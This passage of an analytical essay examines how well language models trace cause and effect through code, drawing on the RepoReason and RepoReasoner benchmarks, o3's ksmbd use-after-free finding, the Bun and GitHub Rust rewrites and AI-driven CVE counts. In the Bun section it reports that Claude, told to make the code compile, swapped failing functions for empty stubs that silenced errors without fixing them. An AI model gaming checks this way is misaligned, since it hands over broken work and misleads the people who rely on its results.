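- Integration width is the number of values that the slice reads but never sets. Here they are `prices`, `member` and `MEMBER_PERCENT`, so the width is 3. The last one counts as an outside input because Python ran line 13 while loading the file, before `checkout` started.

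These are simplified versions. The program that Li and colleagues use also handles default values, built-in functions and functions that wrap other functions. For their own example, a test of a function that computes running totals, it calculates a reading load of 59, a simulation depth of 35 and a width of 3.

Simulation depth, reading load and width can change independently. With a hundred prices in the basket, the shop program's simulation depth rises from 19 to 307, while its reading load and width stay the same. If the bill also depended on a voucher and the customer's country, the width would rise to 5, but the program would take only a few more steps.

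All three describe what the computer did, but a reader may not have to do the same. Someone who sees that the program takes 10 euros off every item can add up the prices of four items and subtract 40, without going through the loop. For that reader, a basket of a hundred items is hardly more difficult than a basket of four.

### RepoReason

Li and colleagues used these measures in their benchmark, RepoReason. They built it from the unit tests of seven Python libraries, which range from 1,200 to about 775,000 lines. Unit tests are short programs that developers write to check their code. They usually contain assertions, such as `assert len(cache) == 2`, which raise an error if they are false. Li and colleagues blanked out the expected value (here, `2`), and an agent had to fill it in. The agent saw the test's code and could search and read the library's files, but it could not edit them. RepoReason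 and the later *RepoReasoner* (2026) draw on code from several files, whereas earlier benchmarks such as CRUXEval (2024) used isolated functions of about ten lines.

Models have probably seen these public tests in training, so Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rewrite each one with new variable names and constants but the same library calls. For example, a test in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, solved the equation 2 sin x − cos x = 0. The rewritten test solves 3 sin x − 2 cos x = 0, which changes the answer from arctan(1/2) to arctan(2/3). Li and colleagues got the correct answers by running every rewritten test rather than by relying on a model's judgment. They also dropped roughly the simplest 13% of tests, as ranked by a formula that gives half its weight to the number of function calls.

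That left 2,492 tasks, with an average reading load of 394 lines, a simulation depth of 94 steps and a width of 8 inputs. The percentages below are the share of tasks answered correctly on the first attempt.

| Model | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0 | 80.3 | 66.8 | 47.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 61.0 | 74.0 | 60.0 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.9 | 75.9 | 53.9 | 30.9 |
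| Kimi K2 | 54.7 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50.6 | 61.4 | 49.2 | 35.5 |

These are all models from 2025, and where they failed is more informative than how often.

The difficulty grades may be biased, because GPT-5.2 assigned them and was also one of the models tested. It graded the tasks after seeing the question and a recording of the run. It came second on the easy tasks and last on the hard ones, as we would expect if it tended to grade tasks as hard when it found them hard itself, though the scores alone can't confirm this. The three measures don't depend on these grades.

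Accuracy did not consistently fall as libraries got larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 79.8% right on both cachetools, which has 1,200 lines, and NetworkX, a library for analysing networks that has 67,000. It scored only 51.1% on SymPy, the largest library, but SymPy also requires the most mathematics. SymPy accounts for 1,000 of the 2,492 tasks, which lowers the averages. Without it, Claude's score would be about 77% and GPT-5.2's about 71%.

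Accuracy fell as each of the three measures rose. Li and colleagues report that it dropped sharply when agents had to read more than about 600 lines, and declined markedly when they had to simulate more than 100 steps. With more than 20 inputs, most models other than Claude got fewer than 40% of the tasks right. Li and colleagues conclude from this that width is the main bottleneck, and that agents have more trouble combining many pieces of information than following a long sequence.

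### Two failures up close

One example is a test from NetworkX. It builds a network of seven points, numbered 0 to 6 and joined by arrows, and lists the paths from point 2 to point 3 or 4. The setting `cutoff=2` allows at most two arrows in a path. Three paths qualify: 2→3, 2→4 and 2→3→4.

The agent gave these three paths and four more, each with three or four arrows. These seven paths would be the correct answer if the question had no cutoff. So the agent did the laborious work of tracing the paths correctly, including one through five points, but ignored the cutoff. This fits the claim that width is harder than depth. But the task had a width of only 10, about half the level at which Li and colleagues saw accuracy collapse. The cutoff was also in the test code in the prompt, so the agent didn't have to search for it in a distant file.

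The other example, from the template library Jinja2, is less convincing. The test groups five people by city and uses San Francisco for anyone whose city is missing. The agent put the person without a city into a second San Francisco group. Li and colleagues say the agent forgot that the function sorts the list before grouping it. But without sorting, the function would merge only neighbours in the list and return four groups, whereas the agent gave three. The agent seems instead to have grouped people by the city on record and filled in the missing city afterwards. That is a mistake about the order of two operations, and it has no clear connection to combining many inputs.

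The measured width of this task was 16, but the inputs include both `env` and `environment`, which are probably two names for the same object. Integration width counts names in the code, so it can exceed the number of separate facts a reader has to combine.

### Is width really harder than depth?

The statistical evidence consists of correlations between each measure and success. A correlation of −1 means that success falls in a perfect straight line as the measure rises, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation.

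| Model | Integration width | Simulation depth | Reading load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.225 | −0.122 | −0.161 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | −0.157 | −0.122 | −0.152 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.234 | −0.158 | −0.188 |
| Kimi K2 | −0.195 | −0.117 | −0.130 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | −0.196 | −0.154 | −0.148 |

Width has the strongest correlation with success for all five models, though it is practically tied with reading load for DeepSeek's model. All the correlations are weak, and even the largest accounts for only about 5% of the variation in GPT-5.2's success. But they aren't negligible, because answers can only be right or wrong, which keeps correlations low. If a model got 65% right on one half of the tasks and 45% on the other, the correlation between which half a task was in and whether the model got it right would be only about 0.2 in size.

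The three measures also tend to rise together, since a task that draws on many inputs usually involves more code and more steps. Li and colleagues therefore calculated each measure's correlation with success while holding the other two constant. The correlation for width shrank to −0.127 but remained clearly different from zero, while those for reading load and simulation depth fell to nearly zero (−0.004 and −0.021). This is their best evidence, but the main text presents it as a result across all models, while the detailed figures are for GPT-5.2 only.

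There are several reasons to doubt that it settles the matter. One is that this kind of correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data. The average simulation depth was 94 steps with a standard deviation of 198, so a few tasks ran to many hundreds of steps while most had far fewer. If going from 50 steps to 100 hurts performance as much as going from 500 to 1,000, a straight line will understate the effect. Width varied much less relative to its average (mean 8.3, standard deviation 7.5), so the problem affects it less. Comparing the effect of each doubling in depth and in width would be fairer.

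A more serious problem is that Li and colleagues recorded calls only to a depth of 3, counting the test itself as 0. This limit would not affect the shop program, where the chain from `checkout` through `total` to `net` reaches only depth 2, but it omits many calls in real libraries. For a sample of 100 SymPy tests, a full recording contained 12 times as many calls as the limited one. For 100 Jinja2 tests, it contained 48 times as many, and calls went as deep as 49. These two libraries supply more than half of the tasks.

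Li and colleagues defend the cap by arguing that the missing calls are mostly low-level routines that add little to the meaning. They also note that the cap applied only to the measurement and that the agents could read everything. They may be right, but the cap still makes simulation depth the least reliable of the three measures on the tasks where depth is greatest. When two measures rise together and one is noisier, this sort of calculation tends to attribute the effect to the less noisy one. The cap may even cause depth to be counted as width. If a routine four calls down sets a value that a function higher up reads, the slicer misses the assignment and may count the value as an outside input.

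The correlations also pool all seven libraries. If SymPy's tasks tend to have many inputs and also require difficult mathematics, width will look harmful even if the mathematics is the actual cause. Comparing tasks within a single library would help separate the two effects.

But the biggest doubt is whether the agents simulated the code at all. SymPy solves 3 sin x − 2 cos x = 0 through a long series of internal steps, but anyone who knows trigonometry can divide by cos x, get tan x = 2/3 and write down the answer. Similarly, one can list the paths in a network of seven points without following NetworkX's search procedure. If a model can work out the result from what a function is supposed to do, it can skip the function's inner steps, and the number of those steps will then have little effect on its accuracy. But it can't skip inputs such as the cutoff, which change the answer whichever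 method it uses.

This would explain why width still mattered when the other measures were held constant, while depth did not. It would not show that models are good at following long chains. If this explanation is right, depth should matter more in a company's private code, where a model can't know in advance what each function does. *RepoProbe* (2026), a later benchmark, cites RepoReason more cautiously, as evidence that working on a whole repository depends on tracking state as well as integrating information across files.

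### Whether the models were thinking

Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every model so that the choice of tokens was not random, and limited the agent's output to 8,192 tokens per step. With these settings, two of the models may not have run as reasoning models.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning effort is "none", the default. Setting a temperature at any other effort produces an error. OpenAI recommends "none" to developers replacing GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, and "medium" or "high" to those replacing o3. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* says the temperature also can't be changed when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is in thinking mode. It suggests starting with at least 16,000 tokens of thinking for complex tasks, about twice what the limit allowed for thinking and answer together.

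Li and colleagues don't say whether thinking was on, and the software that ran the agents may have dropped the temperature setting before it reached the models. If the setting did reach them, both models worked without a separate chain of thought, though they could still write out some steps between file searches. That might help explain why GPT-5.2 finished behind an older DeepSeek model. It would also mean we can learn little from RepoReason about the difference between o3 and GPT-4o.

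When Li and colleagues reran Claude at a temperature of 1, its score rose by one percentage point and the correlations barely changed. The randomness therefore made little difference, but the rerun doesn't show how much thinking would have helped.

### Predicting a value and finding a fault

RepoReason also differs from debugging. The agent has a correctly working library and known inputs, and has to work out what value the code will produce, whereas a programmer with a bug already has the value and is looking for the line that made it wrong. For the shop program, a RepoReason task would be to predict what `checkout` prints for the four prices. The correct answer is 60, and a model could give it without noticing that the customer has paid too little.

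The two skills overlap, since it is hard to explain a wrong result without following the code that produced it. But debugging also requires choosing which of many possible causes to check, and none of the three measures captures that choice.

One could test depth more cleanly by lengthening the chain in the shop program, passing the discount through two more functions, then five, then ten, each making a small change that the model can't guess from the function's name. The number of inputs would stay at three. Each added function would give the model only a few more lines to read, and one could pad the shorter versions with irrelevant functions to make every version the same length. If a newer model still found line 12 when the chain was too long for an older one, the difference would most likely be depth.

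## Bugs and rewrites in real code, from o3 to the models of 2026

In May 2025 Sean Heelan, a security researcher, gave o3 some code from the Linux kernel and told it to look for a bug, to see whether it could find one he had already found there by hand. The results also included a second bug he hadn't known about, which gave his account its title, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025). The experiment is useful here because o3 had no tools for opening other files or running anything, so it had to connect the facts by itself.

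The code came from ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. Kernel developers have since fixed both bugs.

### Two cases of memory freed too early

Both bugs are use-after-free errors, in which code uses memory that the program has already freed. The system can reuse freed memory for other data. Code that still uses the old address may then read or overwrite that data, which can crash the machine or let an attacker take it over. The line that frees the memory and the line that uses it may each look correct, since only their order is wrong.

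The bug Heelan knew about is in the code for logging in with Kerberos, a common authentication system. For each session, ksmbd keeps a record of the user. When somebody logs in on a session that is already valid, the code frees the old record and relies on the next step to create a new one. To see the error, a reader has to combine three facts: the session can already be valid at login, the next step can end without creating a new record, and code elsewhere can still use the freed one. Heelan writes that he could explain the whole code path to a colleague in ten minutes.

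The new bug is in the logoff code, which frees the user record. Newer versions of the file-sharing protocol let two connections share one session. Before freeing the record, the logoff code waits only for requests running on its own connection, so a request on the other connection may still need the record. The server counts how many requests are using the session, but not how many are using the user record inside it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of flaws, gives the same cause, that another thread can be using the record when the logoff code frees it.

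o3's report on this bug made Heelan realize that he had made a mistake of his own. His fix for the login bug was to erase the stored address right after freeing the memory. The logoff code already did that and was still unsafe, because another thread can use the record in the short time between the two operations. Heelan then reread o3's reports on the login bug. In some of them o3 had made the same mistake, but in others it had noticed that shared sessions made this fix insufficient.

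### How much the numbers show

For the first test, Heelan gave o3 the code that handles one command, the functions it calls down to a depth of three, and the code that receives requests. That came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens. He ran this prompt 100 times on o3 and on each of two Claude models. He then gave o3 the code for all the commands, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens, and ran that prompt 100 times.

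| Model | Lines of code | Runs that found the login bug | p-value against o3 on 3,300 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3,300 | 8 of 100 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3,300 | 3 of 100 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3,300 | 0 of 100 | 0.007 |
| o3 | 12,000 | 1 of 100 | 0.035 |

The p-values, which are not in Heelan's post, come from Fisher's exact test. Each is the probability that luck alone would produce a difference at least this large if the two true success rates were equal. o3 and Sonnet 3.7 found the bug 11 times between them in 200 runs, so

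p = 2 × Σ C(100, k) × C(100, 11 − k) / C(200, 11), summed over k = 8, 9, 10, 11

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The sum covers every split at least as favourable to o3 as 8 to 3, and the factor of 2 adds the equally lopsided splits in favour of Sonnet.

A p-value of 0.21 is weak evidence of a difference. Heelan describes o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7 on this benchmark, but the data are consistent with o3 being anywhere from slightly worse to almost ten times better. He would have needed more than 300 runs of each model to reliably distinguish a true rate of 8% from one of 3%. o3's lead over Sonnet 3.5 is much harder to attribute to chance.

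The drop from 8 to 1 is interesting because only the amount of code around the bug changed. Both prompts fit into o3's context window, so the extra code seems to have made the relevant facts harder to connect. But the longer prompt also gave o3 more places to report a problem, including the logoff code, and o3 may have reported a problem in one of those instead. A p-value of 0.035 is also weaker evidence after three comparisons than after one.

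On the shorter code, Heelan reports that o3 found the bug in 8 runs, found nothing in 66, and made 28 false reports. These add up to 102 rather than 100, perhaps because a run or two produced more than one report. It is also unclear how often o3 found the new bug. Willison (2025) says 1 run in 100, but Heelan gives that figure only for the login bug.

All these tests account for chance differences between runs. They can't show how o3 would do on other bugs, because every row of the table concerns the same bug. They also don't isolate the effect of a chain of thought, because the models come from two companies and Heelan doesn't say whether he used Sonnet 3.7's optional thinking mode.

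Heelan also helped the models by telling them to look for use-after-free errors and explaining what ksmbd does. In the shorter test, he included functions down to a depth of three because he knew the login bug required it, which someone searching for an unknown bug could not have known. The longer test is fairer in this respect, but he estimates that it produced about one true report for every fifty false ones.

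Despite that ratio, I don't think the logoff report was a lucky guess. A model that warns often enough that another thread might free some piece of memory will eventually be right, but o3 also pointed out that the code waits only for requests on its own connection, which is why the bug exists. o3 can't have remembered a published fix either, because OpenAI released the model in April 2025 and the catalogue entry dates from May 20. So at least once, without tools, o3 combined several facts from thousands of lines of kernel code, though it couldn't do so reliably.

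### Half a million lines in eleven days

A year later, programmers were giving models much larger jobs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used Claude to translate Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs outside a browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In Zig, programmers must free memory themselves at the right time, and Bun kept having the kind of error that Heelan was looking for in ksmbd. The Rust compiler catches most such errors before a program can run.

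Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, working out how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then traced the code that used each field of every data structure to determine how long the field's memory had to last. This was probably the part of the project closest to following causes through a codebase, because the answer for one field can depend on functions in many files.

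For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 instances worked at once. None of the new code worked at first, and after some reorganization the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Next they ran Bun's existing tests, which are in TypeScript and so didn't need translating. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new version on May 14, eleven days after he started, once the full test suite passed on all six platforms. On Linux alone, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks.

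Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a conflict of interest. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, notes that the price doesn't seem to include the servers that ran the tests, and that no new release had appeared by July 27. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen reports that there was still no release in mid-August, after several announced dates had passed, and counts more than 5,000 open proposals for changes.

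But people were already using the Rust version. Sumner wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had contained it since June. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) reports finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code.

When Sumner told Claude to make all the parts compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which removed the errors without fixing the functions. Sumner stopped this by changing the instructions for the reviewing agents.

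The reviewers also caught mistakes that the compiler had missed. In one case, the new code called a library function to close a connection and then freed the connection's memory. The library finishes closing a little later, so it would have kept using the freed memory. The reviewing Claude had seen only the changed lines and an instruction to assume that they were wrong. It had to know how the library behaves and work out the order of events, much as o3 had to in ksmbd, though over far less code.

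Neither the reviewers nor the tests caught everything. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the rewrite and broke afterwards, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line carried out an operation inside a check on its result. In Zig, Bun's check ran in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent runs only in debugging versions, and the compiler removes it, along with the operation, from the version that users get. As a result, a file was missing from the list that Bun uses to update a web page while a developer edits it, and some updates failed, although the debugging version worked perfectly. The agents missed this small chain of cause and effect when they translated the code.

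### GitHub's rewrite

GitHub similarly moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents. According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, the rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 worth of tokens, and coding agents wrote most of the code. Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software.

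Unlike Sumner, who replaced everything at once, GitHub replaced the old code piece by piece and kept releasing new versions throughout. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 batches of changes and mentions automated tests and human review. The 800,000 lines average more than 6,000 per batch, and Jovanović says that no human read them all. GitHub's confidence in the new version therefore has to rest partly on tests.

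Chacon relied on tests even more openly in *Grit*, which reports that agents rewrote Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, and that the new version passes Git's entire test suite.

### More flaws than people can check

Bug searches like Heelan's have also grown larger. Anthropic had Claude scan nearly 6,000 C++ files in the Firefox browser and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which fixed most of the problems in Firefox 148. While Anthropic's researchers were still confirming the first flaw, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Such an input is much easier to check than an argument about two threads, because anyone can run it and see whether the browser crashes.

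By November 13, 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year in the CVE catalogue, the main public list of software flaws. Another count, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), which reports both figures, quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck as saying that AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the increase. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

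Cisco's security unit, Talos, found that the number of published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code.

These totals are good evidence that models find real flaws in code they have to search themselves, but they don't measure how deeply the models reason. An error in a single line counts the same as one that can be found only by connecting four functions and two threads, so a model that read a million files and noticed only the obvious mistakes would add many entries.

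According to Anthropic's public records, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by early November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. This rate isn't directly comparable with Heelan's one in fifty, because his figure counted everything o3 reported, whereas Anthropic's covers only the sixth of the candidates that the firms had reviewed, and those may not be typical.

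Anthropic also runs a scanner that sends findings to software projects without human review, and its results for curl, a program for transferring data, were less flattering. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's developers decided that 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet ruled on the other nine. Some of the rejected reports may describe ordinary bugs with no security risk, in which case the model could have understood the code but misjudged the bug's importance.

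Repairs have fallen far behind discoveries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of its findings to the developers responsible, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that 629 of those had a confirmed patch. VulnCheck found only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, its public list of individual findings. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads the numbers and notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and repair in their own software.

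We can learn little from this backlog about whether the models understood the code, because human review limits the pace, according to Anthropic, and busy volunteers may leave a good report unread. The duplicates, which rose in the ledger from 2 to about 1,670 in the same two months, are more interesting. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time developers get before a flaw becomes public, from 90 days to 30 for serious ones, partly because different models increasingly find the same bugs. If so, finding these flaws no longer depends on a lucky run by one exceptional model.

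### What a compiler or a test adds

Suppose that a model has a probability p of getting something right in one attempt, and that a reliable check can recognize a correct attempt. With n independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At o3's rate of 8% on the login bug, 28 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. If an automatic check picks out the successful attempt, a model that fails to follow the chain 92% of the time can look reliable to someone who sees only the final result. Heelan had no such check and had to read the reports himself, which is why the false ones mattered so much.

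The formula also shows why a modest improvement in p can have large effects. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. Sonnet 3.5 failed all 100 attempts, which suggests that its true success rate was below about 3%, perhaps far below. Once a newer model succeeds occasionally, a programmer with a good check and enough money can run it until an attempt passes.

Compilers and tests also do more than accept or reject an attempt. A compiler error usually gives the file and line. When a test crashes, the computer can print a stack trace, which lists the function calls that were in progress at that moment, so the agent gets part of the causal chain without having to work it out. Sumner's agents received these traces along with the failing tests. (The effect of such tools is a subject of its own.)

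A rewrite also has the advantage that the original program already works. Bun's Zig files averaged 370 lines, about a ninth of what Heelan gave o3 in his shorter test. If an agent translates each file faithfully, the new version keeps the chains of cause and effect that run between files, even if no agent ever followed one from end to end. The 535,000 lines therefore show how much work the agents did, but little about how far any of them could trace a cause.

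Still, the agents had to write the code that the compiler and tests checked. An agent that made changes at random would never have cleared 16,000 compiler errors or passed Bun's tests, and for a programmer who wants a working program, it hardly matters how the agents did it. On Rothschild's standard of regularly drawing good inferences, their success counts in the models' favour. It is less clear whether the models reasoned in the sense of carrying out an adaptive search. The agents, compiler and tests together carried out such a search, since each step depended on the results of the last, but we can't tell from the finished program how much of it took place inside the model.

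We also can't tell how much of the progress since o3 is due to better models. Sumner had a new model, but he also had 64 copies of it, a translation guide, agents to review the work and a very thorough test suite. He doesn't report trying the same process with an older model.

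## Whether reasoning models trace causes further than earlier models

o3 differed from GPT-4o in its tools and probably its training data as well as in its reinforcement learning, so a better score for o3 can't show which of these made the difference. Two kinds of experiment avoid most of this problem. One starts from a single base model, a network that has only learned to predict text, and compares a version that then had reasoning training with a version that didn't. The other takes one finished model and switches its thinking on and off.

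Either experiment also needs chains with a known number of links. In a practical sense, one model traces further than another if its accuracy stays above a useful level, say 50%, on longer chains. In a stricter sense, its accuracy must also fall more slowly with each added link. Otherwise it may stay above that level on longer chains only because it started from a higher score on the short ones.

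Heelan's runs don't support either comparison because they involved only one bug and used models from two companies. RepoReason measured depth, but two of the models it tested may have been run with thinking turned off. Other studies come closer, but each also lacks something needed for the comparisons.

### Thinking switched on and off

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy with and without a chain of thought on problems grouped by depth. On MATH, a set of competition problems, depth is the number of equations. Without a chain of thought, accuracy fell from 45.5% on the shallowest problems to 15.4% on those with seven or more equations. With one, it stayed between 82% and 88%. The benefit grew from about 40 points to about 70, as expected if thinking helps a model solve deeper problems. The model also wrote more on deeper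 problems, averaging 839 tokens for the deepest group and 558 for the shallowest.

The result for code is harder to interpret. It comes from HumanEval, a set of short functions for the model to write, and depth here means how deeply the code is nested. The model got 28.6%, 17.7% and 0% right without a chain of thought, from the shallowest group to the deepest, and 95.2%, 83.2% and 86.2% with one. Models of this size normally write most HumanEval functions correctly without reasoning first, so the set-up probably also hindered the model in some other way. Nesting inside one function is also very different from a chain of calls across files. And a model can write out steps on request without any reasoning training, as GPT-4o did.

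Many newer models have a built-in thinking control, but its settings mean different things at different companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compares five models with thinking on and off, notes that OpenAI's "none" setting turns reasoning off, while the lowest setting of Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little. With thinking on, the average number of reasoning tokens per question differed between model families by a factor of about a hundred. If turning thinking on doesn't improve a model's results in such a test, the model may have done very little reasoning.

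Results on other tasks are mixed. In *WebCompass* (2026), a test of building web pages, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored 35.0 for implementing the specification with thinking and 42.1 without. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters showed almost no change. *WebCompass* attributes the drop to long chains of thought, which push the specification far back in the context window. If that is right, a long chain of thought tracing through code could have the same effect.

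*SyntaxBench* (2026) covers tasks on individual characters, such as recognizing palindromes. Thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B, which was already close to perfect on most tasks. Neither benchmark requires a model to follow a cause through a program, so the results provide little evidence of how far models can trace causes.

### Questions about two or three pieces of code

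*SWE-QA* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested models on code from real repositories, with 9,072 multiple-choice questions about 12 Python projects. About half the questions require the model to connect the definition of a function or class in one piece of code with its use in another. The rest involve three pieces, in which two functions or classes interact. The models received only the relevant pieces, each up to 1,000 characters long, so they didn't have to search the repository. The percentages below are the share of questions answered correctly.

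| Model | Two pieces | Three pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 69.9 | 54.8 |
| Phi-4-Mini-Instruct | 58.1 | 47.9 |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 59.8 | 50.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 67.6 | 53.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 67.5 | 53.2 |

These comparisons are fairly good because each is between two versions of the same small model or two settings of one model. The thinking version of Qwen scored 5 points lower than the non-thinking version on the two-piece questions and 11 points lower on the three-piece ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it could trace causes further. The reasoning version of Phi gained about two points, and gpt-oss-20b did equally well at both reasoning settings.

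Errors in the answer key may explain some of this. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote the questions, the correct answers and the wrong options. When the same model took the test, it agreed with the key only about 66% of the time, but still outscored DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model more than 200 times its size, which got 61%. Elkoussy and Perez corrected 66 answers, but only where at least 11 of 12 models agreed on a different option. A mistake that only the strongest models could detect would therefore have stayed in the key, and a model that answered that question correctly would have lost a point.

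Some of the questions are also vague. One of the hardest is whether a function introduces "unnecessary dependencies or side effects", which is partly a matter of taste. The smallest model scored 19.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the scoring program probably couldn't read some of the answers. Long chains of thought may also have made answers unreadable to the program. With an unreliable answer key and causal chains of only two or three links, these results are weak evidence against reasoning training.

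### Predicting a value and naming the files

*RepoReasoner*, which Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, has two tasks based on the unit tests of 14 Python projects. In output prediction, as in RepoReason, the model fills in a test's missing value. One test, from the climate modelling library climlab, specifies a surface with 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes and checks the dimensions of the resulting temperature data. The test alone suggests (90, 180), but the correct answer is (90, 180, 1) because code in other files adds a third dimension.

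In call-chain prediction, the model receives a test and a pool of files and must list the files that the test runs. To get the correct list, Wang and colleagues ran each test and recorded every function call. Precision is the share of files the model names that are on the correct list, and recall is the share of the correct list that the model names. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).

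The table gives the results when the models received only relevant files. For output prediction, it shows how often a single attempt was right and how often at least one of five attempts was right.

| Model | Output, one attempt | Output, five attempts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.952 | 0.357 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 66.6% | 72.3% | 0.912 | 0.355 | 0.511 |
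| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 62.4% | 66.9% | 0.817 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7% | 65.7% | 0.913 | 0.387 | 0.543 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9% | 66.3% | 0.295 | 0.196 | 0.235 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8% | 61.0% | 0.413 | 0.292 | 0.342 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8% | 57.6% | 0.908 | 0.370 | 0.526 |

DeepSeek-R1 predicted outputs best, but it beat GPT-4.1-Mini, which is not a reasoning model, by only 2.5 points. R1's lead grew to 8 points with five attempts. The two models come from different companies and probably differ greatly in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

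The fairest comparison is between Qwen-2.5-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model from the same family with extra training on text that DeepSeek-R1 generated. This training is called distillation, and it differs from the reinforcement learning that produced o3. The distilled model scored 4 points lower on outputs and much higher on call chains, but the form of the answers may explain much of both differences.

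On outputs, about 22% of the distilled model's failures, or more than a tenth of all its attempts, came from giving the name of a variable or expression instead of its value. About 35% of Qwen's failures were formatting errors, such as leaving out the quotation marks around text. These mistakes are common enough that a 4-point gap is weak evidence of which model followed the code better.

Qwen's precision of 0.413 on call chains is suspiciously low, because every file in the pool was relevant and any readable answer that kept to the pool should have had a precision of 1. So more than half of Qwen's answers were probably empty, unreadable or full of files from outside the pool. In a harder version, where half the pool was irrelevant, 77% of its failed answers were empty or unreadable.

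If we assume that each answer had a precision of either 0 or 1, dividing recall by precision estimates how much of the chain the usable answers covered. This gives about 71% for Qwen and 41% for the distilled model, which reverses their order by F1. Qwen's usable answers may have come from easier tests, so this doesn't show that it traced calls better. But the distilled model's higher F1 mostly reflects its ability to produce a list of files.

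### Why the models named so few files

Even the large models named fewer than 40% of the files on the list, except Gemini, which named 56%. This is strange because every file in the pool belonged to the chain, so a model could have got a perfect score by copying the whole pool. Wang and colleagues conclude that models identify the files a test imports directly but can't follow the calls any further.

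Another possible explanation for the low recall is that some of the correct files were missing from the pool. The benchmark's description is inconsistent about whether the pool contains every file in the chain or only a subset within a limit of 20,000 tokens. Missing files would make full recall nearly impossible. But when relevant files went from a quarter of the pool to all of it, GPT-4.1-Mini's recall rose only from 0.312 to 0.355, and R1's from 0.339 to 0.357. If missing files had been the main obstacle, the extra relevant code should have helped more.

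Badly formatted file paths don't explain the failures well either. In a hand check of 100 failures, they accounted for at most 8% of any model's errors. For the larger models, at least 73% of the failures were readable lists with the wrong files.

The wording of the question is a more likely explanation. The recording includes every file in which any function ran, however trivial, whereas a model asked for the files involved in a test might list only the main ones. Four models had almost the same recall, between 0.355 and 0.387, although one has 14 billion parameters and another 671 billion. If the difficulty were in tracing calls, the larger model should have done better, so the similar scores suggest that the models interpreted the question in the same way.

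*RepoReasoner* can't show whether reasoning models get further along a chain, because it doesn't break its scores down by chain length. Researchers could compare scores on short and long chains, since the recordings include the number of moves between files. They could also ask a model about one file at a time, and whether any of that file's functions run during the test.

### Following a wrong number upstream

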